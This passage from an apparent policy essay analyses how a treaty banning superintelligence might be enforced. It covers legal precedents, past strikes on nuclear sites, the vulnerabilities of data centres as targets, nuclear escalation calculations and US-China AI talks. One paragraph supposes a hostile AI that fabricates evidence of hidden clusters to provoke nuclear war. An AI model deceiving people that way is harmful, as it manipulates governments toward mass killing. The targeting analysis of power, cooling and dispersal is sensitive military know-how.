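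The Security Council applied the ordinary rules on the use of force to Israel's attack on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Israel said that it had acted in self-defence, because the reactor would have let Iraq make nuclear bombs. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and the reactor was under IAEA inspection. On 19 June 1981, twelve days after the attack, the council unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Even the United States, Israel's main ally, voted in favour. The council imposed no sanctions, however, so the episode supports both critics of pre-emptive force, who cite the condemnation, and governments that expect to go unpunished for using it.

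### States that never signed the ban

Article XII applies to non-parties, but a treaty cannot by itself take away their rights. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties states the general rule that a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Without this rule, the United States and China could agree that India must surrender its chips, and India would be legally bound to do so.

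For states that do join, Article XII can work partly as consent given in advance. The African Union's founding act, adopted in 2000, offers some precedent, since it lets the organisation intervene in a member state in response to genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the members gave that power to their joint assembly, whereas Article XII gives it to each party separately. Consent also counts for less if the government that gave it has since changed its mind, as a defecting state's government presumably would have.

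The Security Council offers the clearest legal way to apply the ban to states that have not joined it, because its decisions bind every UN member. In 2004 it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, whether or not they had joined the relevant treaties. It could similarly impose the ASI ban on all states by declaring any forbidden training run a threat to peace. A resolution adopted with the ban could also authorise force in advance against specific violations, such as operating a large cluster after refusing inspection.

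Such a resolution would need nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If all five supported the ban, most of the legal difficulty would disappear. If Russia stayed outside, the case Yudkowsky discussed in 2023, it could veto the resolution. The drafts try to work around the veto, but under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's Charter duties override its duties under other treaties. The parties' promise not to punish one another therefore doesn't make a strike on a third country lawful.

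Supporters of strikes may argue that sovereignty never included a right to endanger everyone else. International law accepts a limited form of this principle. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms and forests in the United States. The tribunal ordered compensation and controls on the smelter, and the United States had not claimed a right to attack it. Compensation would be useless after human extinction, so the principle probably justifies stopping the development of superintelligence beforehand. But it doesn't establish who may stop it, or how many governments must agree that the danger is real.

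### What earlier strikes achieved

The notes to the drafts cite several precedents for Protective Actions, including the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. They don't cite the attack on Osirak or Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor, although both are closer examples of a strike on an unfinished project.

| Attack | Target | Damage | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
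| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | Osirak reactor, before it started | Destroyed | Iraq never rebuilt it, but began a secret weapons programme using enrichment |
| United States and Britain on Iraq, December 1998 | About 100 military and missile-related sites | Many hit, but no banned stockpiles existed | No inspections for almost four years |
| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | Reactor near completion at Al Kibar | Destroyed | No known attempt to rebuild |
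| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan and other sites | Severe, but its extent is disputed | Inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium, and war resumed in February 2026 |

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel attacked before the reactor held nuclear fuel, since bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Yudkowsky argues that without the raid Iraq might have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

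Dan Reiter, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that Iraq's reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, partly because inspectors and French technicians would have noticed, and that the attack did little to delay Iraq. In 2011 Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, concluded that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one because of it. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but Iraq was still close to a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

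Both effects could be real. France did not replace the reactor, so Iraq lost its easiest source of plutonium. But the strike also gave Saddam Hussein a reason to spend far more on a hidden route to a bomb. Nobody can know whether he would have ordered a bomb anyway. The hidden programme was also harder to bomb. According to the US Air Force's survey of the 1991 Gulf War, planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the war began, and inspectors later identified more than 20 sites.

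In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. American commanders estimated that they had set back its missile programme by a year or more. But Iraq no longer had chemical weapons to destroy, and after almost four years without inspections the enforcers knew less about the country than they would have if the inspectors had stayed.

The strike on Syria was the most successful of the four. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert that American officials later described as a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and levelled the site, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Few governments protested, and Syria could hardly demand redress for the loss of a reactor while denying that it had one.

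The American decision not to take part shows that governments can interpret the phrase "credible evidence" differently. US intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant to extract plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to attack for that reason. Israel considered the same building a threat to its existence and bombed it. Two allied governments with similar intelligence would therefore have applied Article XII differently.

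The attack on Iran was much larger. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 deaths, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. Those figures cover the whole twelve-day war, in which Israel also attacked missile bases, military commanders and nuclear scientists.

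Within days, officials disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, whereas the director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since restarting a few centrifuges takes far less time than rebuilding an industry.

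Much of the remaining uncertainty concerned the uranium Iran had already enriched to 60%. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 strikes, and the agency could no longer say where the material was. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. That war makes it impossible to know how long the 2025 strikes alone would have delayed the programme, but they evidently didn't end the dispute.

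The four cases suggest that a strike works best against a single unfinished facility that the targeted state cannot easily replace. They are too few to establish a rule, and governments chose the targets partly because they expected the strikes to succeed.

### Attacks on data centres

Data centres have already been targets in war. Microsoft reported that a Russian cruise missile hit a Ukrainian government data centre early in the 2022 invasion. Ukraine lost little data because it had begun moving its records to cloud servers in other countries.

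The newsletter The Drey Dossier reports that drones hit Amazon cloud facilities on 1 March 2026, a day after the new attack on Iran, and links the same infrastructure to AI that the American military was using. TRENDS's *Has Iran Exposed Everything?* attributes the operation to Iran and interprets it as an attempt to blind American military AI, and as a shift from stealing data to destroying the buildings that hold it.

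Interrupting a cloud service is easier than enforcing a ban, because a service may fail if it loses one site for an hour, while a secret training project can wait and resume. The attack does show that a state can reach a data centre without stealth bombers. Rough (2025) observes in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* that these facilities weren't designed for an era of great-power competition. Most are large, thin-walled structures with power and cooling equipment in the open.

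### A data centre as a target

The history of strikes on nuclear sites is only a partial guide, because an AI project has different weak points.

| | Enrichment plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Easy to hide, since centrifuges use little power | Conspicuous at 100,000 chips, ordinary-looking at 1,000 |
| Power and cooling | Modest | Heavy, with much of the equipment outdoors |
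| Civilian users | Few | Often many |
| Replacement | Iran makes its own centrifuges | Most states must import the chips |
| Dispersal and burial | Possible, as at Fordow | Practical for small clusters, slow and costly for large ones |
| What can leave before an attack | Enriched uranium, in heavy containers | The model, on a portable drive |
| Danger to neighbours | Toxic uranium gas | Mainly fire and fuel |

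Because data centres need so much electricity, an attacker could target the power supply instead of the chips. Destroying the substation could stop the work without killing anybody in the computer halls, and large transformers can take years to replace. But data centres often have backup generators. A 150 MW site would need about 50 diesel generators of 3 MW each to keep everything running, and an attacker would have to destroy them too or block their fuel. The chips would also survive, so the state could move them to another building. Attacking the power supply is best for stopping work for a few weeks while demanding inspection, and destroying the chips causes a longer delay.

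Under a chip embargo, a strike on a data centre could cause a longer delay than bombing did in Iran. Iran rebuilds centrifuges in its own workshops, but a country under embargo can't make H100s. If a strike destroyed 100,000 of them, the state might take years to recover the lost capability. Export controls therefore make military force more effective, as long as the controls hold.

As with sabotage, better algorithms would gradually undo this advantage. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, about 11,000 chips could do the work of the lost 100,000 after two years. Critics are therefore right that the effect of strikes is temporary. Supporters can reply that even two years might be enough for the target's leaders to change their minds or for a new government to take power, as long as the ban also slows research.

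Strikes on data centres face a difficulty that no strike on a nuclear facility faced, because a state can copy a half-trained model every day and send the copy elsewhere. If the parties destroy a cluster of 100,000 chips on day 100 of a 134-day training run, a state with a copy and a hidden reserve of 10,000 chips can complete the last 34 days of work in 340 days, a delay of about ten months. If they attack on day 135, the model already exists, and running it takes far less hardware than training it did.

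The enforcer would therefore want to strike early, but the evidence is weakest then. Israel knew for years that France was building a reactor at Osirak. Syria disguised its reactor at Al Kibar as an ordinary building, and Israel identified it only months before the attack, largely from photographs taken inside. By contrast, an unfinished data centre can look the same, even from inside, whether it will train a forbidden model or host a bank's accounts. Waiting until the chips arrive and the country refuses inspection would prevent many mistaken strikes, but at a site with 10,000 chips, the strike would probably come after the first illegal training run.

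Silicon Canals reports that experts expect the threat of strikes to encourage smaller, more widely distributed data centres. In the earlier example, a state spread 100,000 chips over a hundred sites. If the enforcers found 80% of those sites and destroyed 90% of the ones they found, 28,000 chips would survive, enough to repeat the Grok-3 run in about 16 months. The enforcers would have fought a full air war, bombing 72 sites in one country, without stopping the project.

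Burial is another way to protect a cluster. Fordow lay under perhaps 80 metres of rock, and the United States dropped 12 of the raid's 14 giant bombs there. Only American aircraft can deliver that weapon, so enforcing a ban against deep bunkers would depend heavily on one member. But a buried data centre has to release much more heat than Fordow did, which makes it more vulnerable. Even 10,000 H100s give off about 15 MW of heat, which has to reach the surface somewhere. An attacker could aim at the cooling outlets, power lines and tunnel entrances, though crews could repair those in weeks or months.

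### Civilian users and civilian projects

The same large data centre may store hospital records, process payments and run military software. The Intercept (2026) notes that the Pentagon uses Google's general public cloud as well as separate networks. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a server holds military or civilian data. Lawfare adds that an enemy can attack companies because it associates them with military operations, even mistakenly.

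The law of war lets a state attack an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. The international lawyer Ioannis Kalpouzos considers a data centre used solely or mainly for military purposes a lawful target. An army's cluster would qualify, but a typical ASI project might not, because a private company training a general-purpose model may be doing no military work. Its data centre would then be a civilian object, which states cannot lawfully attack, however dangerous they believe the research to be.

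Supporters would have to argue either that ASI is inherently a weapon or that the law needs a new category for civilian work that threatens everyone. The first argument is plausible when a government plans to use the system against its rivals, but much weaker when a company hopes to sell it to businesses. Article XII doesn't address this problem. It directs parties to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is looser than the usual rule that civilian harm from an attack must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

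Some technology companies want to power data centres from nuclear power stations, which have special protection under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions. China has joined the protocol, but the United States has not. An enforcer could usually attack the lines connecting the station to the data centre instead of the station itself, but any city supplied by those lines would also lose power.

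Governments can reduce the danger to civilians before any crisis. States have mixed military and commercial systems so thoroughly that nobody could separate them during an attack, according to an assessment by Miah Hammond-Errey for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited by Silicon Canals. A ban could require the largest AI clusters to be kept separate from the computers that hospitals and banks use, with their own power connection. An enforcer could then disable a cluster without disrupting many other services. Owners would lose some efficiency, and a defecting state might instead move civilian services into the building as a shield.

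Warning the staff could also save lives. A data centre can't be moved, so an attacker could announce the hour of the strike and give people time to leave. A few hours would be enough to copy out the model, but not to remove the 12,500 servers needed to hold 100,000 H100s. If the aim is to destroy hardware, the main drawback of a warning is that it alerts the air defences.

### Enforcement as a pretext

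A state could use the ban as an excuse for a war it wanted anyway. The Cyprus treaty of 1960 is a worrying precedent because, like Article XII, it gave individual states a right to act for a limited purpose. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the new country's constitution, and if they failed to agree on a joint response, each could act alone, but only to restore the constitutional order. Turkey invoked this right in July 1974 and landed troops after a Greek-backed coup. Although the coup government fell within days, the Turkish army advanced again in August and has held the northern third of the island ever since.

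A Security Council mandate doesn't remove the risk that limited strikes will grow into a campaign to overthrow the government. In March 2011 the council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya but ruled out a foreign occupation. NATO's air campaign ended seven months later, after Muammar Gaddafi had been overthrown and killed. Russia and China, which had abstained, complained that NATO had exceeded its mandate. Gaddafi had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and North Korea cited his fate as a reason to keep its own. A leader asked to hand over AI chips in return for an end to the bombing might refuse for the same reason.

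The two drafts address this by banning regime change, but the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* gives a reason to doubt that a written ban will be enough. It argues that in the 2026 war on Iran the United States stopped pretending to comply with the law, whereas earlier governments had at least offered contested doctrines of preventive self-defence. It also describes the American raid on Caracas in January 2026, in which troops killed dozens of people and captured President Maduro. A government that doesn't look for legal cover doesn't need Article XII as an excuse and wouldn't feel bound by the article's limits.

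The attacker's own AI programme is a better test of its motives. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the American think tank CNAS suggested that strikes could keep China from being first to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities, though the summary may well simplify what CNAS wrote. A strike with that aim would protect a lead in the race, whereas a strike under a ban is supposed to end it, but the two would look identical from the air. Article XII lets any party attack, whether or not it is complying with the ban itself. Parties could make compliance a condition and require the attacker's own data centres to be open to inspectors at the time.

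Inspectors could also examine the ruins. After the attack on Al Kibar, the IAEA found traces of uranium even though Syria had cleared the site. Ten thousand H100s would leave the wreckage of 1,250 servers, and many of the parts carry serial numbers. A country bombed by mistake would have a strong reason to let inspectors search for chips. If they found none, the parties could make the attacker pay for the damage, and would be less likely to believe it the next time it claimed to have credible evidence.

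## When the defecting state has nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other governments bombed them. A nuclear-armed defector could respond to the loss of a data centre by destroying cities. Nine states have nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, the two countries most able to build ASI.

### The risk Yudkowsky would accept

In his 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange. He said nuclear-armed allies should state openly that they would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs. Vice reported this as a call to threaten countries with nuclear attack, a reading Yudkowsky rejected within days. He meant the risk that the owner of a bombed data centre might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and he thought the allies should strike even if the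 owner threatened to do this.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky considers a hypothetical case in which North Korea, with about 50 warheads, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He says diplomats should tell its leaders that the project terrifies the United States and China, and that conventional weapons will destroy it unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because it would not survive the war that followed. But he thinks this risk should not prevent a strike on the data centre.

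He wants the threat stated plainly because wars often start when one side fails to predict what the other will fight over. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook polite British warnings for weakness. But Hitler also went ahead after a clear commitment. He had ordered the invasion for 26 August, postponed it after Britain signed a formal alliance with Poland on the 25th, and invaded on 1 September. The alliance may have delayed the invasion by six days, but it could not undo Britain's having given way over Czechoslovakia a year earlier.

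North Korea is also an easier case. It has no advanced chip industry, it depends on China for most of its trade, and in Yudkowsky's example it faces the United States and China together. If China defected, the United States would be threatening a country with about 600 warheads, by SIPRI's 2025 estimate. If the United States defected, China would be threatening a country with more than 5,000. Under the November draft, either country could veto an inspection on its own soil, so the other would probably have to act on its own intelligence.

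### The brinkmanship critique

Soon after the TIME article appeared, a critic on an online forum asked what would happen if Xi Jinping decided that AI was about to kill everyone and threatened to bomb data centres in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1%, because Washington would suspect a bluff and would expect more ultimatums from China and others if it gave in. It would probably speed up its research and hide its data centres. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or start a war that might turn nuclear.

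This example would be different if the United States had joined a ban, because American officials would have helped write the rule, China would have accepted the same limits, and inspectors would be in both countries. The critic replies that a nuclear power that never signed would still face a bare ultimatum. That seems right, and it is a reason to put more effort into recruiting nuclear powers than into threatening them.

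Such threats can sometimes work, though. In October 1962 President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, blockaded the island and prepared to attack it. He reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, but only after Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. The threat probably helped because the demand was narrow and Khrushchev got something in return. An enforcer of an ASI ban might similarly offer to close some of its own data centres or open them to inspection.

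The critic also argues that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options. Governments could spend trillions on making AI safe, cut off the defector's chip supply or impose sanctions, and the danger would be lower in a world that took it so seriously. This is a good reason to compare a strike with the next best measure instead of with doing nothing. The argument is weaker once a great power is already training a forbidden model, because safety research elsewhere wouldn't stop the training and sanctions would probably be too slow.

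The critic also considers the policy unjust. If Uganda built an AI to find a cure for a local disease, foreign governments could bomb the country under a treaty it had never signed. Nuclear weapons make this more unfair, because an enforcer would be far more willing to bomb Uganda than Russia. If governments saw the ban enforced only against states that couldn't retaliate, some would have a new reason to build nuclear weapons.

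A last objection is that a hostile AI seeking a nuclear war could fabricate evidence of hidden clusters in Russia and wait for the enforcers to attack. If an AI could do that, the ban would have come too late. But people can forge evidence too, as they did with the documents about uranium from Niger, so the danger exists even without such an AI.

One defender of Yudkowsky replied that he was only describing how a treaty would be enforced, since at least some treaties are backed by force. Another participant answered that most are not, and that states often rely instead on economic penalties or on threatening to break the treaty in return. This is true of most arms control, but threatening to break the treaty in return suits an ASI ban badly, because a state that punished a violation by restarting its own programme would add a second project that might kill everyone.

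### When a strike is worth the risk of war

A strike on a nuclear power lowers one risk and raises another. It is worth making only if

f × d > w × c

where f is the chance that a finished ASI would be fatal, d is how far the strike lowers the project's chance of success, w is how far it raises the chance of nuclear war, and c is the cost of that war as a fraction of the cost of an AI catastrophe.

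The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the project has a 50% chance of producing ASI and a strike would halve it, so d is 25 percentage points. The strike would also raise the chance of nuclear war by 10 points, and the war would be a quarter as bad as the AI catastrophe, so the right-hand side is 2.5 points. For an enforcer who thinks ASI is 90% likely to be fatal, the benefit of a strike is 22.5 points, nine times the right-hand side. For an enforcer who thinks the likelihood is 2%, the benefit is 0.5 points, a fifth of the right-hand side. The break-even point is 10%, the low end of Geoffrey Hinton's estimate.

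| Change to the example | A strike breaks even if the chance that ASI is fatal is |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| War would cost half as much as the AI catastrophe | 20% |
| Sabotage alone, with no risk of war, would cut the project's chance to 35% | 25% |
| The strike raises the chance of war by 40 points | 40% |
| War would cost as much as the AI catastrophe | 40% |
| The strike cuts the project's chance only to 45% | 50% |
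| The strike cuts it only to 45% and raises the chance of war by 40 points | Never |

The harm from war is the most contentious number. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, over 60% of humanity, mostly by famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. That would raise the break-even point from 10% to about 25%. People who care about future generations would lower it again, because humanity could recover from a nuclear war but not from extinction. But a president decides for one country, and if retaliation would destroy that country, may see little difference between nuclear war and extinction. The president would then need to think ASI at least 40% likely to be fatal for the risk of war to be worth taking.

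Two recent conventional attacks on nuclear powers did not lead to nuclear use. India bombed Pakistani air bases in May 2025, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers a few weeks later. But both attacks were limited, and neither was meant to take away something the target thought would decide its future. A state with an ASI project might see its data centre that way.

The fall of 25 points may be an overestimate. A state with a copy of the half-trained model and a reserve of chips might be set back only months, and a great power could replace hardware sooner than North Korea could. A nuclear war would also destroy the coalition that enforces the ban, so the surviving states might resume the work unopposed.

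A reader commenting on an online copy of the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argued that people should distrust any extreme plan whose main support is a quick calculation of expected value. The table partly supports that objection, because modest changes to made-up numbers reverse the answer. But leaving the project alone is also a gamble, and an enforcer who refuses to estimate the risks is still choosing between them. The calculation is probably best used before a crisis, to find out which facts matter most. One result is that any measure that stops a great power without bombing it, even an awkward one like mutual kill switches, would be worth a good deal of money and inconvenience.

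### What the defector thinks the enforcer believes

A defecting government would make the same calculation to judge whether the enforcer would strike. If Beijing thought Washington put the danger of ASI at 2%, it would conclude that a strike would do the United States five times as much harm as good, and would dismiss the threat as a bluff. It might do so even if the president privately put the danger at 90%. Deterrence therefore depends more on what the defector thinks the enforcer believes about the danger of ASI than on the danger itself.

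Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that the allies should announce their fear even if it was mistaken, because they would still act on it. The worst case would be that the Russian government expected the allies to back down while the allies felt they had to attack.

An enforcer may not deter a defector just by announcing its fear. In the earlier model of deterrence, a leader with as much to gain as to lose is deterred only by at least a 50% chance of being stopped. If that leader sees only a 30% chance that the enforcer is truly frightened, and expects a strike only in that case, the threat fails. The enforcer could raise that estimate by taking steps a less frightened government would avoid, such as closing its own largest AI projects or letting foreign inspectors into its military data centres. A government still urging its companies to build faster would struggle to convince others that it is afraid.

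Fear of domination, like fear of extinction, could make a threat believable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as many advocates of an American ASI project do, that the first state to build ASI could defeat every other military, including its nuclear forces. If so, even a rival with no fear of extinction would have a reason to attack the project. Suppose an enforcer thinks ASI has a 2% chance of causing extinction and will otherwise make the defector dominant, which the enforcer considers a tenth as bad. The benefit of the strike in the first example then rises from 0.5 points to about 2.9, just above the strike's expected harm. But a government that fears domination also has a reason to build ASI itself.

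The enforcers may in turn doubt the defector's threat, because nuclear retaliation over a ruined data centre would invite the destruction of the defector's whole country. Each side then has a reason to look more reckless than it is. The economist Thomas Schelling described how this works in nuclear crises. Neither side would choose war, but each can take steps that make one more likely to start by accident, and hope that the other backs down first.

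An enforcer could reduce the chance of an accident by keeping its attack well away from missile bases, early-warning radars and command posts, and by telling the target at once what it was hitting and why. The drafts' ban on regime change matters most when the target has nuclear weapons, because a leader who thinks the attack is the start of a campaign to overthrow him has much less to lose by using them.

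### Whether law can bind a nuclear power

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is partly an argument against individual violence. Yudkowsky reasons that attacking one company or researcher would achieve nothing because others would carry on, so only a rule that holds everywhere could work. Another critic of the essay agreed with him about violence but denied that international law could prevent extinction either.

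The critic's main example is Ukraine, which agreed in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, and neither the United States nor Britain sent troops. They had not failed to carry out a military threat, because the memorandum obliged them to respect Ukraine's borders and, in some cases, to go to the Security Council, but not to send troops. But the case does show how much a nuclear arsenal protects an aggressor. One reply was that Western countries gave Ukraine enormous help and would have done more had they thought the war threatened all of humanity. Perhaps they would have, but nobody has seen a government weigh a fear of extinction against a fear of nuclear war.

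The critic also argues that the NPT deterred only states that didn't strongly want a bomb, since North Korea joined and built one anyway. The same respondent points out that 21 years passed between North Korea's accession in 1985 and its first test. Technical difficulties and a lack of money may explain much of that delay. Still, a delay of two decades would give researchers a long time to work on controlling AI.

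The Soviet biological weapons programme is better evidence for the critic. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and secretly employed tens of thousands of people to break it. Western intelligence missed the scale of the work for years. Unlike the AI drafts, the convention had no inspections, so its design caused some of the failure. It is harder to blame the design for how the enforcers responded. After a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, the American and British governments raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev in private and imposed no penalty. They didn't want to endanger their other business with a nuclear superpower, including arms reductions and the future of Germany. An American president with proof of a secret Chinese cluster might be tempted to do the same.

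The critic concludes from cases like this that a flawed ban would be worse than none, because the most careful AI companies would stop and authoritarian governments would continue. This fairly describes a ban without inspections or chip controls. More generally, he argues that leaders act on the payoffs they perceive, and many think the first country to build ASI would win. If they are wrong, a ban might need much less enforcement.

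### Whether self-interest could replace force

Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments that understand the danger to comply, but *If Anyone Builds It* still calls for strict enforcement against the rest. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders share an awareness of the danger, the prospect of conflict may be enough on its own to enforce a treaty.

Their argument rests on a distinction from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and both end up worse off. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather cooperate as long as the other does, and cheats only out of fear that the other will. Katzke and Futerman think the choice between racing to ASI and refraining is a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are these:

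| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state refrains | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If s is the chance that the rival refrains, refraining is worth 10s and racing is worth 2s + (1 − s), or 1 + s. Refraining is better when s is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, a state should keep to the ban even if it thinks the rival is probably cheating, so even very imperfect verification could be good enough.

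The result depends on assigning a value of only 2 to winning the race. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons for this low value. Rivals might attack the project before it finished. ASI would bring military dominance only if its abilities increased very suddenly, which is when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. Even if they kept control, a few people would hold enough power to end democracy at home.

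A leader who thinks ASI can be controlled would reject the second reason, and a dictator who expected to control it might find the third attractive. That leaves the fear of attack, so the argument still relies on rivals being willing to fight, though it may show that a treaty doesn't need to spell out military enforcement.

Suppose a leader values sole control of ASI at 20 on the same scale, and losing control of it at zero. If the rival refrains, racing is worth 20 times the probability the leader assigns to keeping control. Above 50%, that exceeds the 10 from mutual restraint; at 80%, it is 16. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

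The rival could still deter this leader by threatening to race as well. If the rival noticed the cheating in time and restarted its own programme, the leader's payoff from cheating would fall from 16 to 1, so a 40% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. But the rival would have to catch up with a project that had a head start, and if the threat failed, the result would be the race that the ban was meant to prevent.

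Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state that cares only about its own survival builds superintelligence. In their example, the United States is 90% confident that it could control superintelligence, but thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It therefore chooses to build, because building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and refraining carries a 20% risk.

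The more confident a government is that it could control an ASI, the more reliable the ban has to be to keep it from racing. The government in this example would refrain if inspections and chip controls cut the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10%. If it were 99% confident of control, that chance would have to fall below 1%, which no verification system is likely to achieve.

The ban would have to survive many governments over a long time, and it could fail if just one of them were that confident. If each of the nine nuclear states had an independent 5% chance per decade of producing a leader with that confidence, the chance of at least one such leader in ten years would be 37%. Success in safety research might raise that chance. After a few decades of work on control, some laboratory would probably announce that it had solved the problem, and its government would want to believe it.

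Self-interest could still be the main reason a nuclear-armed state complies. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both came to think superintelligence was more likely than not to kill them, neither would have much reason to cheat, and moderately good verification would reassure them. Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than the technical means of verification.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

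The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about stopping it. After President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

The United States and China don't quite agree on what to call their AI dialogue. The White House said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But in the official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Americans call it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean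 that the two sides are discussing a ban on ASI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

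An incident channel could help an enforcing government ask about a suspicious site, admit to sabotage or explain a limited strike before the other side assumed the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. But an incident channel gives neither side a right to inspect anything, and a government hiding a forbidden project would be unlikely to report it.

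Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

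The idea builds on a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. If both governments keep to it, a conventional strike would be less likely to set off an automated nuclear response. The understanding doesn't limit what AI systems either country may train.

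Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Xi has sounded friendlier to international rules, but his proposals are mostly about sharing AI. In July he offered to help developing countries build up their AI and praised open-source models, which would be very hard to take back under a ban.

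A leader thinking of building ASI would conclude from these speeches that neither great power is likely to risk a war to prevent it. In the strike calculation, both governments are behaving as if f were small. A serious accident could change that, but a threat made in the following weeks would be harder to believe because it would contradict years of earlier statements.

Beijing can reasonably see US chip restrictions as part of a race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. An enforcer of a ban would want similar rules, but Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models.

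Some Americans want their government to change course. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, one of the three men who proposed MAIM and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban ASI, VOA reports. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they will probably have to decide on tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

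## Withdrawal from the ban and return to compliance

A dispute over a forbidden AI project could end without force if the state running it gave up its means of building superintelligence, either as a condition of leaving the ban or in return for an end to sanctions. Article XV of the 2025 drafts sets the terms for leaving. Neither draft has an article on how a state that has cheated or left can return.

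### Leaving under Article XV

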